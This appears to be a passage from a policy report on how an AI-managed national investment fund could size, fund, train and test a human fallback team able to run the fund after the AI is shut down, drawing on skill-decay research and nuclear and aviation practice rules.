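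| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of performance might therefore fade after the AI is removed.

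The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a serious loss. Its margin of error allows for a fall among the experienced doctors from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. Ordinary learning could also have hidden a loss among the less experienced doctors, most of whom were in the trial for about two years. The AI didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much.

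Other colonoscopy studies had results similar to the Norwegian one. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after doctors began using AI, though over that time the doctors may have improved for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI performed better in later examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinical reasoning and AI, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian research, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

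The colonoscopy evidence probably understates the risk for a fund. Doctors who use AI still guide the camera, inspect the bowel wall and remove growths dozens of times a month, whereas someone on a fund's fallback team might go years without placing an order or approving a payment. The accountants are a better comparison because they handed over the whole calculation, though the evidence about them is weaker.

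### Students, programmers and pilots

AI can also prevent people from learning a skill. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which students had unrestricted access to the AI model GPT-4 during four 90-minute sessions. On later exams taken without it, they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had access. A version that gave hints but withheld the answers caused no such drop.

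Shen and Tamkin found something similar among programmers in 2026. In their experiment, as described by Gan and Gan, AI assistance affected how well people learned an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code), and the outcome depended on how they used the AI. A newly hired analyst who asks the AI manager to explain a hedge and then calculates the next one alone will probably learn more than a colleague who only reads the finished answer.

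Neither experiment measured what happens to people who knew the subject well and then stopped practising. The best evidence on that is older and comes largely from aviation. In a 2014 simulator study, Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation kept more of their ability to handle the controls than of the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Park and colleagues report that 38 to 44 per cent of pilots failed basic simulator tasks that test whether they understand the aircraft's situation.

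Recent practice may matter more than long experience. Gan and Gan describe a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, who had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precise landing approach by hand. Recent flying predicted performance better than total flying experience or years since flight school. Pilots who fly more may differ in other ways, so the study can't prove that practice caused the difference. Still, it suggests that an owner should not count on a fallback team of veterans who last traded ten years ago.

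According to Gan and Gan, a 1998 meta-analysis of studies of unused skills by Arthur and colleagues found that skill at cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy decays faster than skill at physical tasks. This is a concern for a fund, where nearly all the work is mental and a numerical error can be expensive. A 2020 review by Vlasblom and colleagues found that how well people in safety-critical jobs retain skills depends on their initial training, their later practice and the complexity of the task.

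Park and colleagues try to estimate how fast skills fade by fitting a mathematical model to several of these studies. Their rate is 2 per cent a week for colonoscopy and 0.2 per cent a month for flying. Without practice, a team would lose half its ability in about eight months at the colonoscopy rate, but in 29 years at the flying rate.

This range is too wide to be of much use for planning, and even its two ends are doubtful. Park and colleagues estimated each rate from a single result, so they could not use the data to test the model. Their figure for colonoscopy assumes that the Polish doctors handed over their work completely, but the doctors were doing nearly half their examinations without AI. For flying, they treat the share of pilots who failed a test as the share of ability that the average pilot had lost, but the two may differ.

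The model also predicts that people who have lost almost all of a skill can hardly recover it, because learning depends on what they already know. The accountants' experience suggests otherwise, at least for people who still understand the surrounding work and can get outside teaching. Frimpong argues more modestly that ability does not return on its own when an organisation withdraws an AI system. The accountants needed about two years of deliberate effort to recover, but a fund would have to meet its first margin call within a day.

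### How much of this applies to running a fund

None of these studies tested people who run investment funds. The main difference between investing and flying or medicine is that investors find out more slowly whether they were right. A doctor can get a laboratory result within days, but an investor may lose money on a share bought for good reasons, or do well for years despite being careless.

It can take a long time to detect a loss of investment skill from a fund's returns. At Norway's fund, the average gain over the benchmark is only 0.42 times the yearly variation in that gain, so by the usual statistical standard it would take about 23 years of results to distinguish a skilful team from one with no skill. A team could lose all its ability to choose investments and retire before its returns made the loss clear. And while an AI manager makes the decisions, the team has no results of its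 own to examine.

A fallback team that holds the benchmark would mostly do routine work such as settling trades and answering margin calls. These procedures have written rules, and a bank or broker waiting for cash or securities will usually notice a mistake soon. The entries below are the author's judgments.

| Task | What people are most likely to lose | When a mistake would probably show |
|---|---|---|
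| Answering margin calls | Speed, and the confidence to dispute a wrong demand | The next business day |
| Settling trades | Familiarity with each market's current deadlines and forms | Within a few days |
| Responding to takeover offers and share sales | The habit of reading notices closely | At the deadline, when it may be too late |
| Placing very large orders | A sense of how much the market can absorb | Within weeks, as higher trading costs |
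| Valuing private assets | The ability to challenge an estimate | Months or years later, often when the fund sells |
| Choosing individual shares | Current knowledge of companies | After many years, if ever |

Quick feedback has limited value if it begins only after the shutdown. A settlement clerk who has forgotten a deadline will find out the next morning, but the fund will already have incurred the penalty. Routine work also changes while people are away from it. Staff at the accounting firm stopped keeping track of tax rules, which changed nearly every year, because the software was updated for them. A fund that trades in dozens of countries would face changes in each one, so even a person with a perfect memory could return with knowledge that was five years out of date.

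The accounting case also shows that routine work can go wrong for a long time when no outsider checks it promptly. The missing allocations went unnoticed for two years because nobody was waiting for them each day. The same could happen at a fund with foreign tax reclaims or the valuation of a wind farm. The most serious lapses are therefore likely to be in routine work that no bank or broker depends on and that the AI manager had been doing without being asked.

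A team that has lost skill can partly make up for it by being more cautious. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the organisation caught only 21.5 per cent of errors when its excellent checker failed. With no extra skill, it could catch 50.6 per cent if its staff accepted false alarms on 20 per cent of sound work instead of 5 per cent. At a fund, that would mean holding up one correct payment in five for a second look. The team could tolerate the delay for an ordinary share purchase due in two days, but hardly for a margin call due in two hours.

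Staff turnover may be a greater threat than forgetting. Suppose a tenth of a fund's employees leave and are replaced each year. Seven years after the AI manager took over, which is how long the accounting firm relied on its software, fewer than half of the staff would ever have run the fund without the AI. The newer employees might understand the AI's reports very well, but somebody would have to teach them the work from the beginning.

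## How many people to keep in reserve and what they cost

A fallback team starts to shrink on the day it takes over, because members resign, retire or fall ill, and their replacements may need years of training before they can work unaided. An owner that needs 60 people throughout a long shutdown therefore has to start with more than 60. Gan and Gan give a simple rule for calculating how many more.

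### A rule for the size of the reserve

The rule takes three numbers. R is the capability the owner needs at all times after a shutdown. The share of capability that survives from one period to the next is q, so q is 0.9 if a tenth is lost each period. L is the training lead time, the number of periods it takes to train someone to do the job unaided.

If the fund has capability K when the AI manager stops, it has qK one period later and q²K after two. People who start training on the day of the shutdown first count in period L. Until then the original team has to be large enough on its own, and in the last period before help arrives it has shrunk to q^(L − 1) × K. That amount must be at least R, which gives the rule:

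K ≥ R ÷ q^(L − 1)

In Gan and Gan's example, an organisation needs a capability of 1 and loses a tenth of what it has each period, and training takes four periods. If it starts with exactly 1, it has 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 in the next three periods, so it is short from the first of these. To still have 1 in the third period, it needs to start with about 1.372 (1 ÷ 0.729).

Suppose a fund needs 60 qualified people, loses 10 per cent of them a year and takes three years to train a new one. It has to start with about 74 (60 ÷ 0.81). That number falls to 67 after one year and 60 after two, and the first trainees are ready at the end of the third.

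All three inputs are assumptions. The requirement of 60 people is a round number for illustration, 10 per cent is a plausible rate of staff turnover, and three years is a guess at how long it takes to learn to settle trades or manage an index portfolio without help. The answer is sensitive to the turnover rate and the learning time, as the table shows with the requirement held at 60.

| Yearly loss | 2 years to train | 3 years to train | 5 years to train |
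|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 63 | 66 | 74 |
| 10 per cent | 67 | 74 | 91 |
| 20 per cent | 75 | 94 | 146 |

After a shutdown, the yearly loss should come mainly from people leaving, because those who stay get daily practice at running the fund and should stop forgetting how. Before the shutdown, forgetting matters a great deal, because only people who can still do the job count under the rule. If a quarter of the people on the list would fail a test, the fund needs 99 names to have 74 qualified people.

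Even a starting team of 74 is a little too small. The rule counts in whole years, so it allows the team to fall below 60 during the third year, just before the trainees arrive. A fund that needs 60 people until the third anniversary has to start with 82. The rule also assumes that the average number of people leave. If each person independently has a 10 per cent chance of leaving each year, a team of 74 has only slightly more than an even chance of still having 60 members after two years. To be 95 per cent sure of having 60 until the third anniversary, a fund would need to start with about 92.

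A fund needs fewer qualified people in reserve if some trainees are already partway through when the shutdown comes. Gan and Gan's full rule subtracts these trainees from the number needed as they qualify. If six people finish training every year, they replace the six who leave, and 60 qualified people are enough from the start. The fund would then employ 78 people, including three classes of six trainees. Almost any fund that maintains a reserve will have trainees, since it also has to replace people who leave in years without a shutdown. But training may stop after a shutdown because the experienced staff who teach are busy running the fund. An owner who expects that should keep the full 74 qualified people, plus about 22 trainees to maintain that number.

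The extra people matter only in a long shutdown. If the owner has already approved a successor that can start within six months, the team shrinks by only about 5 per cent before it hands over, and 63 or 64 people would be enough.

The owner should apply the rule to each skill separately, because there can be enough people in total but too few with a particular skill. Gan and Gan illustrate this with ICLR, a large AI research conference. Between 2024 and 2025, its submissions rose by 60 per cent and its list of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide what to accept, rose by only 32 per cent, so each handled 14.1 papers instead of 11.6. A fund could double its settlement staff and still have too few people with authority to approve a payment.

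Small specialities also need proportionally more spare people. Suppose the fund needs four people who understand its offshore wind projects. Under the rule, it would keep five, but with the same 10 per cent annual chance of each person leaving, there is about a one in four chance that fewer than four remain after two years. With seven, that chance falls to about 3 per cent. Training each person in two specialities would be cheaper than hiring three spare experts for every speciality.

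### Why an owner who minimises costs keeps too few

The rule gives the number of people a guarantee requires. An owner who only minimises expected costs will usually choose fewer, and fewer still as the AI improves. The table gives fuller results from Gan and Gan's simulation of an automated checker, in which the organisation pays for all the harm that missed errors cause.

| Automated checker | Routine work people keep doing for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
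|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Skilled people help this organisation by catching errors that the checker misses on ordinary days and errors that occur when the checker is down. A stronger checker leaves them fewer errors to find on ordinary days, but keeping them skilled costs the same. The organisation therefore cuts back until the remaining benefit covers the cost. It cuts practice on real work before it cuts training, because in the simulation the first hours of training cost less than practice.

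Over a long history of working and failed periods, the organisation with the strong checker still does better on average, missing 8.8 per cent of errors compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weak checker. During failures alone it does worse, missing 41.3 per cent compared with 23.0 per cent. An owner who cares only about the average would accept that trade, but one who wants to be able to dismiss the AI manager at any time should not.

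With the strong checker, guaranteeing that people can always catch half of all errors costs about 15 per cent more than aiming only for a low average. The combined cost of upkeep and harm rises from 0.701 to 0.807 per period, in arbitrary units, which is still less than half the 1.835 with the weak checker. The guarantee uses up only a small part of what the strong checker saves, so an owner who can afford an excellent AI manager can probably afford the reserve as well.

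If a fund takes three years to train a settlement specialist, waiting until the AI fails to start training would be too late. The reserve does look much more valuable after a failure. In the version with the medium checker, a first unit of human skill is worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. An organisation in the simulation can respond to that increase quickly because new training counts from the next period.

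An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even fewer people in reserve. With the medium checker, an organisation that pays for 30 per cent of the damage catches 23 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 per cent for one that pays for all of it. A fund's managers are in a similar position if they answer for this year's costs while citizens bear the losses from a failed shutdown.

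These results concern checking for errors, and running a fund differs in ways that mostly strengthen the case for a guarantee. The benefit of checking is proportional to the share of errors caught, but a fund that meets only half its margin calls is in default. Harm at a fund therefore rises abruptly once the team is too small for an urgent task, so keeping a minimum number of people matters more than their average skill. The simulated checker is also unavailable a fifth of the time. A fund's AI manager would presumably stop far less often, which gives an owner trying to minimise costs even less reason to pay for a reserve.

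The case is also weaker for a fund because it can hire index firms, wait before making some decisions, or have a second AI system ready. Gan and Gan acknowledge that such alternatives can reduce the necessary human reserve to zero. Their simulation is also only an illustration, so the direction of the effect is more believable than the percentages.

### Which people to keep in practice

A fund with a limited budget for practice has to decide which staff get to practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) studies a firm whose AI does a task better than its workers but sometimes fails. The firm can give its workers more of the work, which lowers output today but builds skill it will need when the AI is down.

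If the workers cannot easily leave, the firm does best by giving the most practice to the least skilled. They have the most to learn, so an hour of practice improves them more, and the firm pays lower wages for the skill it builds. The firm stops training a worker who reaches a skill level good enough for an emergency. Workers who will stay above that level without practice get none.

The answer can reverse when workers can move to a competitor, and a firm that wants to keep its best people may give them the most practice. Workers who can leave prefer jobs that build valuable skills, and skilled workers care about this most because an improvement raises their market wage by more. Giving them practice also costs the firm less because their output is closer to the AI's.

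This second case seems closer to a national fund's position. Singh and colleagues assume for most of their analysis that firms pay standard wages and compete through the work they offer. Public funds often have limited freedom over pay. NBIM, for example, aims for pay that is competitive but generally not market-leading. In its 2025 staff survey, employees said their main motivations were the fund's reputation and the content of their jobs. A settlement expert whose job was to watch an AI manager settle trades could find better-paid and more interesting work at a bank.

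The fund would also have to accept that other employers benefit from its training. In an example from Singh and colleagues, one of two identical firms trains workers, while the other relies on hiring them later and earns about 4 per cent more per worker. Norway's fund could let banks train its traders, as long as banks still need human traders. Once most banks use AI managers too, there may be nobody left to hire, and a fund that relied on banks for training would find this out when its own AI manager was shut down.

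Mobility can also reduce training overall. If workers choose employers mainly for other reasons, such as location, a firm gains few recruits by offering practice and still loses some of the people it trained. A fund in a small capital city with few rival employers is less likely to lose trained staff. It could concentrate on training junior staff well enough for an emergency, while giving the few people it could not replace enough real work to keep them.

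Singh and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of AI progress that owners may confuse. Capability is how good the AI's work is when it functions, and reliability is how often it functions. A firm whose workers cannot leave has reason to cut its reserve if it expects reliability to rise, but not if it expects only capability to rise, because people step in only when the AI is down. Gan and Gan reach a different result on capability because the people in their model also catch errors while the checker is working. Which model fits a fund depends on whether its people still improve the AI manager's decisions or only wait to replace it.

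If the reserve team's only job is to take over after a shutdown, higher returns from the AI manager would be a poor reason to cut its staff. A lower risk of shutdown would be a better reason, but that risk depends on more than technical reliability. A government can withdraw a model, or the fund's owner can lose confidence in it, even when it works perfectly.

A more reliable AI also makes skill harder to maintain, because staff learn partly by handling its failures. With parameter values from one of Singh and colleagues' illustrations, workers keep their skill if 57 per cent of the work passes through them when the AI fails 45 per cent of the time. If it failed 1 per cent of the time, the same formula would require 98 per cent. A fund cannot put nearly all its work through people and still have an AI manager, so its team would need to practise separately from the AI's daily work.

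### The augmentation trap

A manager who fully understands skill loss may still cause it. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a manager who chooses how much of a worker's job to give to AI. The worker's skill gradually moves towards a level set by the share of the job they still do, so an analyst who uses AI for half the work eventually has half of their potential skill.

Suppose a fully skilled worker produces 1 unit of output without AI, and the part of the AI's contribution that doesn't depend on the worker's skill is also 1 unit. Using Caosun and Aral's formulas and the other values from their chart of this case, the manager's best choice is to give an eighth of the job to AI. Output immediately rises by 11 per cent, then falls as the worker's skill fades, and settles 1.6 per cent below its starting level. The manager expects this and adopts the AI anyway, because the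 early gains are worth more to them than the small permanent loss.

That may be a reasonable decision if the same person receives the gains and bears the loss. In the augmentation trap, they are different people, and the worker ends up worse off than without the AI. In Caosun and Aral's example, a manager who expects to stay for three years gives 26 per cent of the work to AI, while a worker with a ten-year horizon would choose 14 per cent. Under the manager's choice, the worker's skill settles at 75 per cent of its potential instead of 86 per cent.

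At a national fund, citizens would bear much of the loss. They own the fund for generations, while a chief executive or finance minister may leave within a few years and never face a shutdown. Caosun and Aral define the trap in terms of the worker's welfare, but note that the same conflict can arise between managers and long-term shareholders. An owner can reduce this conflict by writing the size of the reserve into the mandate, so that a chief executive cannot cut the reserve to improve one year's figures.

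New recruits' skills may be the hardest to protect. Caosun and Aral show that when AI helps beginners much more than experts, the two groups' skill levels can diverge permanently. Beginners hand over the whole job and lose what little skill they had, while experts keep working unaided and reach their full potential. In one illustration, the dividing line is a third of a person's potential. People who joined a fund after the AI manager took over would probably start below such a line, so the fund would have to require them to do some work by hand even when that was plainly inefficient.

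Nobody has tested these economic models on an investment fund, and most of their numbers are assumed. They are useful because their different assumptions lead to a similar warning.

### What the payroll would cost

Norway's fund gives a rough idea of what a reserve would cost. Its manager, NBIM, had 678 employees at the end of 2025. Its management costs for the year were NOK 7,537 million, which is 3.8 basis points of the assets it managed, or NOK 11.1 million per employee. At that rate, a reserve of 74 people would cost NOK 823 million a year, or about 0.4 basis points of the fund.

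This overstates the cost of adding people, because it includes fees to outside managers (39 per cent of the total) and custody (6 per cent), neither of which would rise much if NBIM hired 74 more employees. Leaving them out almost halves the estimate. Counting only salaries and performance pay, which came to NOK 1,661 million in 2025, reduces it much further, but omits the pensions, offices, market data and software that employees also need.

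| Costs included | Per employee | 74 people | Share of Norway's fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| All management costs | NOK 11.1 million | NOK 823 million | 0.39 basis points |
| All except outside managers and custody | NOK 6.1 million | NOK 452 million | 0.21 basis points |
| Salaries and performance pay | NOK 2.4 million | NOK 181 million | 0.09 basis points |

The middle row is probably the best estimate. The cost could be higher if the team needed separate trading software, or if the fund had to pay extra to keep good people in a job with little to do. It could be lower if many of the 74 already worked at the fund, supervising the AI manager or looking after property.

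The number of people is more uncertain than the cost of each one. NBIM's market exposure strategy, the closest of its strategies to a benchmark portfolio, cost 1.3 basis points in 2025. That is about NOK 2.6 billion, three times the highest figure in the table. It includes a share of NBIM's general costs, as well as securities lending and skilful trading that a fallback team could drop. Even so, the gap suggests that 60 people would be too few to run a fund of this size unless index firms did most of the trading. If the fund needed 200 people, the reserve rule would give about 247, costing NOK 1.5 billion, or 0.7 basis points.

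A reserve costs a smaller fund proportionally more, because many of the tasks do not shrink with the money. At roughly ten kroner to the dollar, 74 people would cost about $45 million a year. For a $100 billion fund that is 4.5 basis points, a larger share of assets than NBIM spends on all its operations. Such a fund would do better to give most of the portfolio to index firms after a shutdown and keep people only for payments, private assets and supervision. If that took 12 qualified people, the rule would give 15, at a cost of $9 million a year, or 0.9 basis points.

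A cap on management costs can put the reserve at risk. Norway's finance ministry sets a yearly limit on the management costs it will reimburse. For 2025 the limit was NOK 8.1 billion, and NBIM's costs measured against it were NOK 6.6 billion, which left more than enough to pay for a reserve of 74 people. In a tighter year, a manager under a cap would look first to cut people who seemed to have nothing to do. A separate budget that the manager could spend only on the reserve would remove the incentive to cut them.

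### What practice with real money would cost

People who only watch an AI manager will not stay qualified, so the fund also has to pay for practice. It could let the team run part of the fund by hand. If the team manages 2 per cent of the fund and earns 1 percentage point a year less than the AI manager would have earned on the same money, the whole fund earns 0.02 percentage points (2 basis points) less. For Norway's fund, that is NOK 4.3 billion a year, more than nine times the middle estimate of the payroll.

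The cost of practice depends mainly on how much the AI manager outperforms the team. If it beat the team by only 0.19 percentage points, the margin by which NBIM has beaten its benchmark since 2013, practice would cost about 0.4 basis points. If it beat the team by 3 percentage points, practice would cost 6 basis points. A better AI manager raises this cost, as it does the return forgone during a shutdown, and an owner who reviews the cost each year will want to shrink the team's share.

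A large fund can give its reserve team a much smaller share to manage without losing much practice. Two per cent of Norway's fund is NOK 425 billion, far more than a team needs to learn how to settle trades, answer margin calls and follow an index. The team could practise the same tasks with 0.2 per cent, or NOK 43 billion. If the AI manager's return were 1 percentage point higher than the team's, the cost would fall to 0.2 basis points of the whole fund. The team would learn less about placing very large orders, but it could study those in exercises. A $100 billion fund has less room to reduce the share, since 0.2 per cent of it is only $200 million.

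Mistakes would probably add little to the cost. NBIM recorded 178 unwanted operational incidents in 2025, from IT failures to human error, with a combined financial effect of NOK 142 million, or less than a tenth of a basis point of the whole fund. An out-of-practice team would make more mistakes per trade, but it would handle a small fraction of the money.

Payroll appears in the accounts, but the cost of practice is a slightly lower return that nobody can measure exactly. An owner could therefore keep paying the reserve team without noticing that the AI manager had stopped giving it money to invest. The mandate should specify both the number of people in the reserve and the minimum share of the fund they manage.

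### How likely a shutdown must be for the reserve to pay

The reserve breaks even when the yearly chance of a shutdown equals the reserve's yearly cost divided by the loss it would prevent. For example, a reserve that costs 2 basis points a year and would prevent a loss of 100 basis points breaks even if the chance of a shutdown is 2 per cent a year.

The loss prevented is how much less the fund would lose in a shutdown with a prepared team than without one. Most of the return lost while the AI manager is gone doesn't count, because a fund with a prepared team would lose that too, but any time the team saves does. If the AI manager beat the benchmark by 1 point a year and preparation brought in a permanent successor six months sooner, the fund would save 0.5 per cent of its value. Avoiding a default on its currency hedges or a forced sale of shares could save much more. The table uses prevented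 losses of 0.2, 1 and 3 per cent and the middle estimate of cost per employee, and assumes that practice money earns 1 point less than it would under the AI manager.

| Reserve | Yearly cost | Break-even chance if it saves 0.2% | If it saves 1% | If it saves 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund, 74 people running 0.2% of it | 0.4 basis points | 2% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Norway's fund, 74 people running 2% of it | 2.2 basis points | 11% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
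| $100 billion fund, 15 people running 2% of it | 2.9 basis points | 15% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| $100 billion fund, 74 people running 2% of it | 6.5 basis points | 33% | 6.5% | 2.2% |

If the team saved 1 per cent of Norway's fund in a shutdown, the cheaper reserve would be worth its cost even if shutdowns came only once in 250 years. The version with more practice would be worth its cost if they came at least about once every 45 years. For a $100 billion fund with 74 people, they would have to come at least once every 15 years.

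There is no record of AI managers from which to estimate how often they are shut down, but human managers offer a rough comparison. In 2025, NBIM ended 17 of the about 114 external mandates it had at the start of the year, or 15 per cent. Dismissing the manager of an entire fund is a much bigger step than ending one of a hundred contracts, so the rate would surely be lower. But AI managers face a risk that human firms mostly do not: in 2026, the US government twice ordered some or all users to stop using a supplier's models. Given this evidence, it would be hard to argue that shutdowns happen less often than once in 45 years.

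The owner should leave scheduled replacements out of the calculation, along with any shutdown in which a second AI system could safely take over.

The break-even chance is also calculated as if a loss in a crisis were no worse than the same loss in a good year. A government may need its fund most during a recession, when markets are falling and a shutdown would do the most damage, so it might reasonably pay more for a reserve than the table suggests. The table also leaves out how the reserve affects the supplier's behavior.

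An owner who cannot estimate the chance of a shutdown can instead set a minimum by deciding which functions people must always be able to perform, working out the cheapest team that could perform them, and asking whether the cost is acceptable. Gan and Gan point out that a minimum does not depend on the probability of rare failures, which an organisation can seldom estimate from its own history. For Norway's fund, 0.4 basis points is NOK 0.9 billion a year, about a ninth of what the fund already spends on management. A $100 billion fund facing a bill of 6.5 basis points should first simplify its portfolio and sign contracts with index firms, then recalculate how many people it needs.

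## Keeping the team practised and testing it

Once an owner has decided how many people to keep in reserve, it has to keep them practised and test them regularly. US law already requires nuclear plants and airlines, whose staff may have to take over from automatic systems with little warning, to do both.

### Rules that require recent practice

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses* requires an operator at a US nuclear power plant to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence. That is 56 or 60 hours, about a ninth of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under a qualified colleague before resuming, including a complete tour of the plant and the shift handover procedures.

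Operators also take written examinations and an annual operating test. Where the plant's design allows, they practise twelve situations every year, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, and fifteen more every two years. One of the fifteen is a malfunction in an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction. Operators can practise on a simulator instead of the real reactor, provided it behaves like the plant and has similar controls.

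Airline pilots have a lighter requirement. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires them to have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, either in the air or in an approved simulator. A pilot who lapses has to make three more in front of a check pilot, who simulates an engine failure during one take-off. The rule does not specify how much of this flying a pilot must do by hand.

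In January 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, encouraged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA could not tell how often pilots did so. The auditors visited nine randomly selected airlines, and only two analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 per cent of the time, but nobody had checked that figure across the industry. None of the initial simulator programmes that the auditors reviewed specified how long pilots had to practise flying by hand.

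Two of the nine airlines discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One told its pilots to restrict it to "low-threat" environments, but its managers admitted that their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in them. A pilot who examined others on the FAA's behalf said that most of them switched on the autopilot as soon as they could during a graded flight, to reduce the chance of a mistake.

Pilots' opinions of their own skill were also unreliable. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80 per cent of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 5 on manoeuvres where the FAA's standard required 4. A fund should therefore rely on software logs that record who did which task without the AI manager, rather than on what staff say about their own practice.

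Regulators differ on whether to set a fixed amount of practice. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a set of non-binding recommendations for airlines, encourages pilots to sometimes fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, but advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports them. The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017) lets airlines replace a fixed number of training hours with training and tests based on proficiency.

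Nuclear regulation is moving the same way. For a new class of advanced reactors, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program* sets no fixed number of shifts. Each plant proposes its own programme for keeping operators proficient, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must approve. The plant must examine every operator at least once every 24 months and remove anyone who fails from duty until they have retrained and passed. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) shows that the commission is also revising the licensing rules for existing plants, although their minimum number of shifts was still in force in August 2026.

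A fund should probably set a minimum number of hours, even though nobody knows how many a settlement specialist needs and hours alone do not prove competence. An auditor can easily check hours, and a chief executive can't cut a fixed minimum as quietly as a general promise of training. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations borrow three things from the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided work, a periodic unaided test, and a supervised return for people who fall below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how well people must perform, so a fund could start with a guess and adjust it as test results came in.

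A fund could meet the reactor minimum. If each of the 74 people in the reserve described earlier did 56 hours of manual work a quarter, they would do 4,144 hours in total, or about eight full-time jobs. An eight-seat desk that never used the AI manager could therefore keep the whole reserve in practice if people took turns.

### Ways to practise

What those eight people should do all day depends on which skills they most need. The entries in this table are the author's judgments.

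| Method | What it trains | What it misses | How it turns into approving the AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a small part of the fund by hand | The whole job, from choosing a trade to checking that it settled | Very large orders and unusual holdings | Staff look up the AI manager's trades and copy them |
| Keeping a paper portfolio beside the real one | Decisions about the whole fund, such as when to rebalance | Settlement, brokers and the effect of real orders on prices | Staff fill it in from the AI manager's reports |
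| Rotating staff through operations | Current deadlines, forms and contacts at the custodian | Judgment about the portfolio as a whole | Staff click "approve" on a queue that the AI manager has prepared |
| Simulating crises | Setting priorities, teamwork and rare events | Speed and accuracy in routine work | Staff ask the AI manager what to do, or follow a plan it wrote |
| Scheduling days without the AI manager | Cooperation between departments | Any task that takes longer than a day | The AI manager does the work the night before and staff sign it off |

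Running part of the fund by hand is the best foundation for practice because real banks and brokers respond to what the team does. If someone enters the wrong account number, the trade fails and the broker calls. As the previous section showed, 0.2 per cent of a large fund is enough for this, and the lost returns are modest. The team should have its own computers and broker accounts, and should not see the AI manager's trades until a week after they are made. An auditor can then compare the two sets of trades. If the team keeps buying the same shares as the AI manager a few hours later, somebody has found a way to see the AI manager's trades early.

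A paper portfolio costs almost nothing, so the team can practise with the full size of the fund. It can work out which NOK 880 billion of shares it would sell after a boom, and in what order. But its results will look too good, because imaginary sales don't push down prices. The team should record each decision, with the time and reason, before it sees what the AI manager did. Singh and colleagues list this practice among the methods institutions already use to keep workers involved, along with settings where nobody may use AI and a minimum number of cases people must handle alone before they get access to it.

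Rotating staff through departments keeps them practised only if those departments still have manual work to do. If the AI manager settled every trade, staff sent to the settlement department for a month would only watch a screen. The owner could reserve two or three countries where people always settle trades, answer company notices and reclaim taxes by hand. The owner should include at least one country with awkward rules and change the selection every couple of years, because staff who handle only Swedish shares will not know the deadlines in Brazil.

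Crisis exercises lose much of their value when people know what is coming. A 2013 NASA study, cited by the auditors who examined the FAA, presented pilots with emergencies both in the predictable form common in airline training and in a less predictable one. The responses pilots had learned in training did not seem to carry over well to realistic conditions. The FAA also advises airlines that well-known exercises may not measure a pilot's real skill, and recommends unexpected ones. Someone outside the team should therefore write the fund's scenarios and combine problems that staff have only faced separately, such as a disputed margin call on a day when the custodian's website is down.

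Days without the AI manager are the only method that involves everyone, including staff who don't think of themselves as part of the reserve. For example, the legal department may discover that it has been using the AI manager to find contracts. But staff can get through a single day by postponing whatever is difficult, so the owner should pick the dates at random, forbid the AI manager from preparing work for them, and have staff clear the backlog the next day without its help.

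For most funds, staff would get enough practice at routine work by running a manual desk with real money and permanently handling a few countries without the AI. Two or three surprise exercises a year would let them practise for rare events. If money is tight, the paper portfolio is the easiest to drop, because an interim portfolio close to the benchmark requires few large decisions.

### Recruiting when there is no industry to hire from

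Once banks also rely on AI managers and stop training traders and settlement staff, the fund would have to train its own from the beginning. The reserve of 74 would need seven or eight beginners a year, plus a few more to cover dropouts.

Beginners who learn alongside AI can fail in ways that experienced staff do not. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, distinguishes between losing a skill through disuse, never acquiring it, and acquiring a flawed version that looks like real learning. It describes a junior doctor who had a flawless AI-written note but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. It also cites an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than no explanation did, and the students' confidence stopped reflecting whether they were right. At a fund, a recruit who had learned from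 a faulty AI manager how to value toll roads would confidently repeat its mistake after the shutdown.

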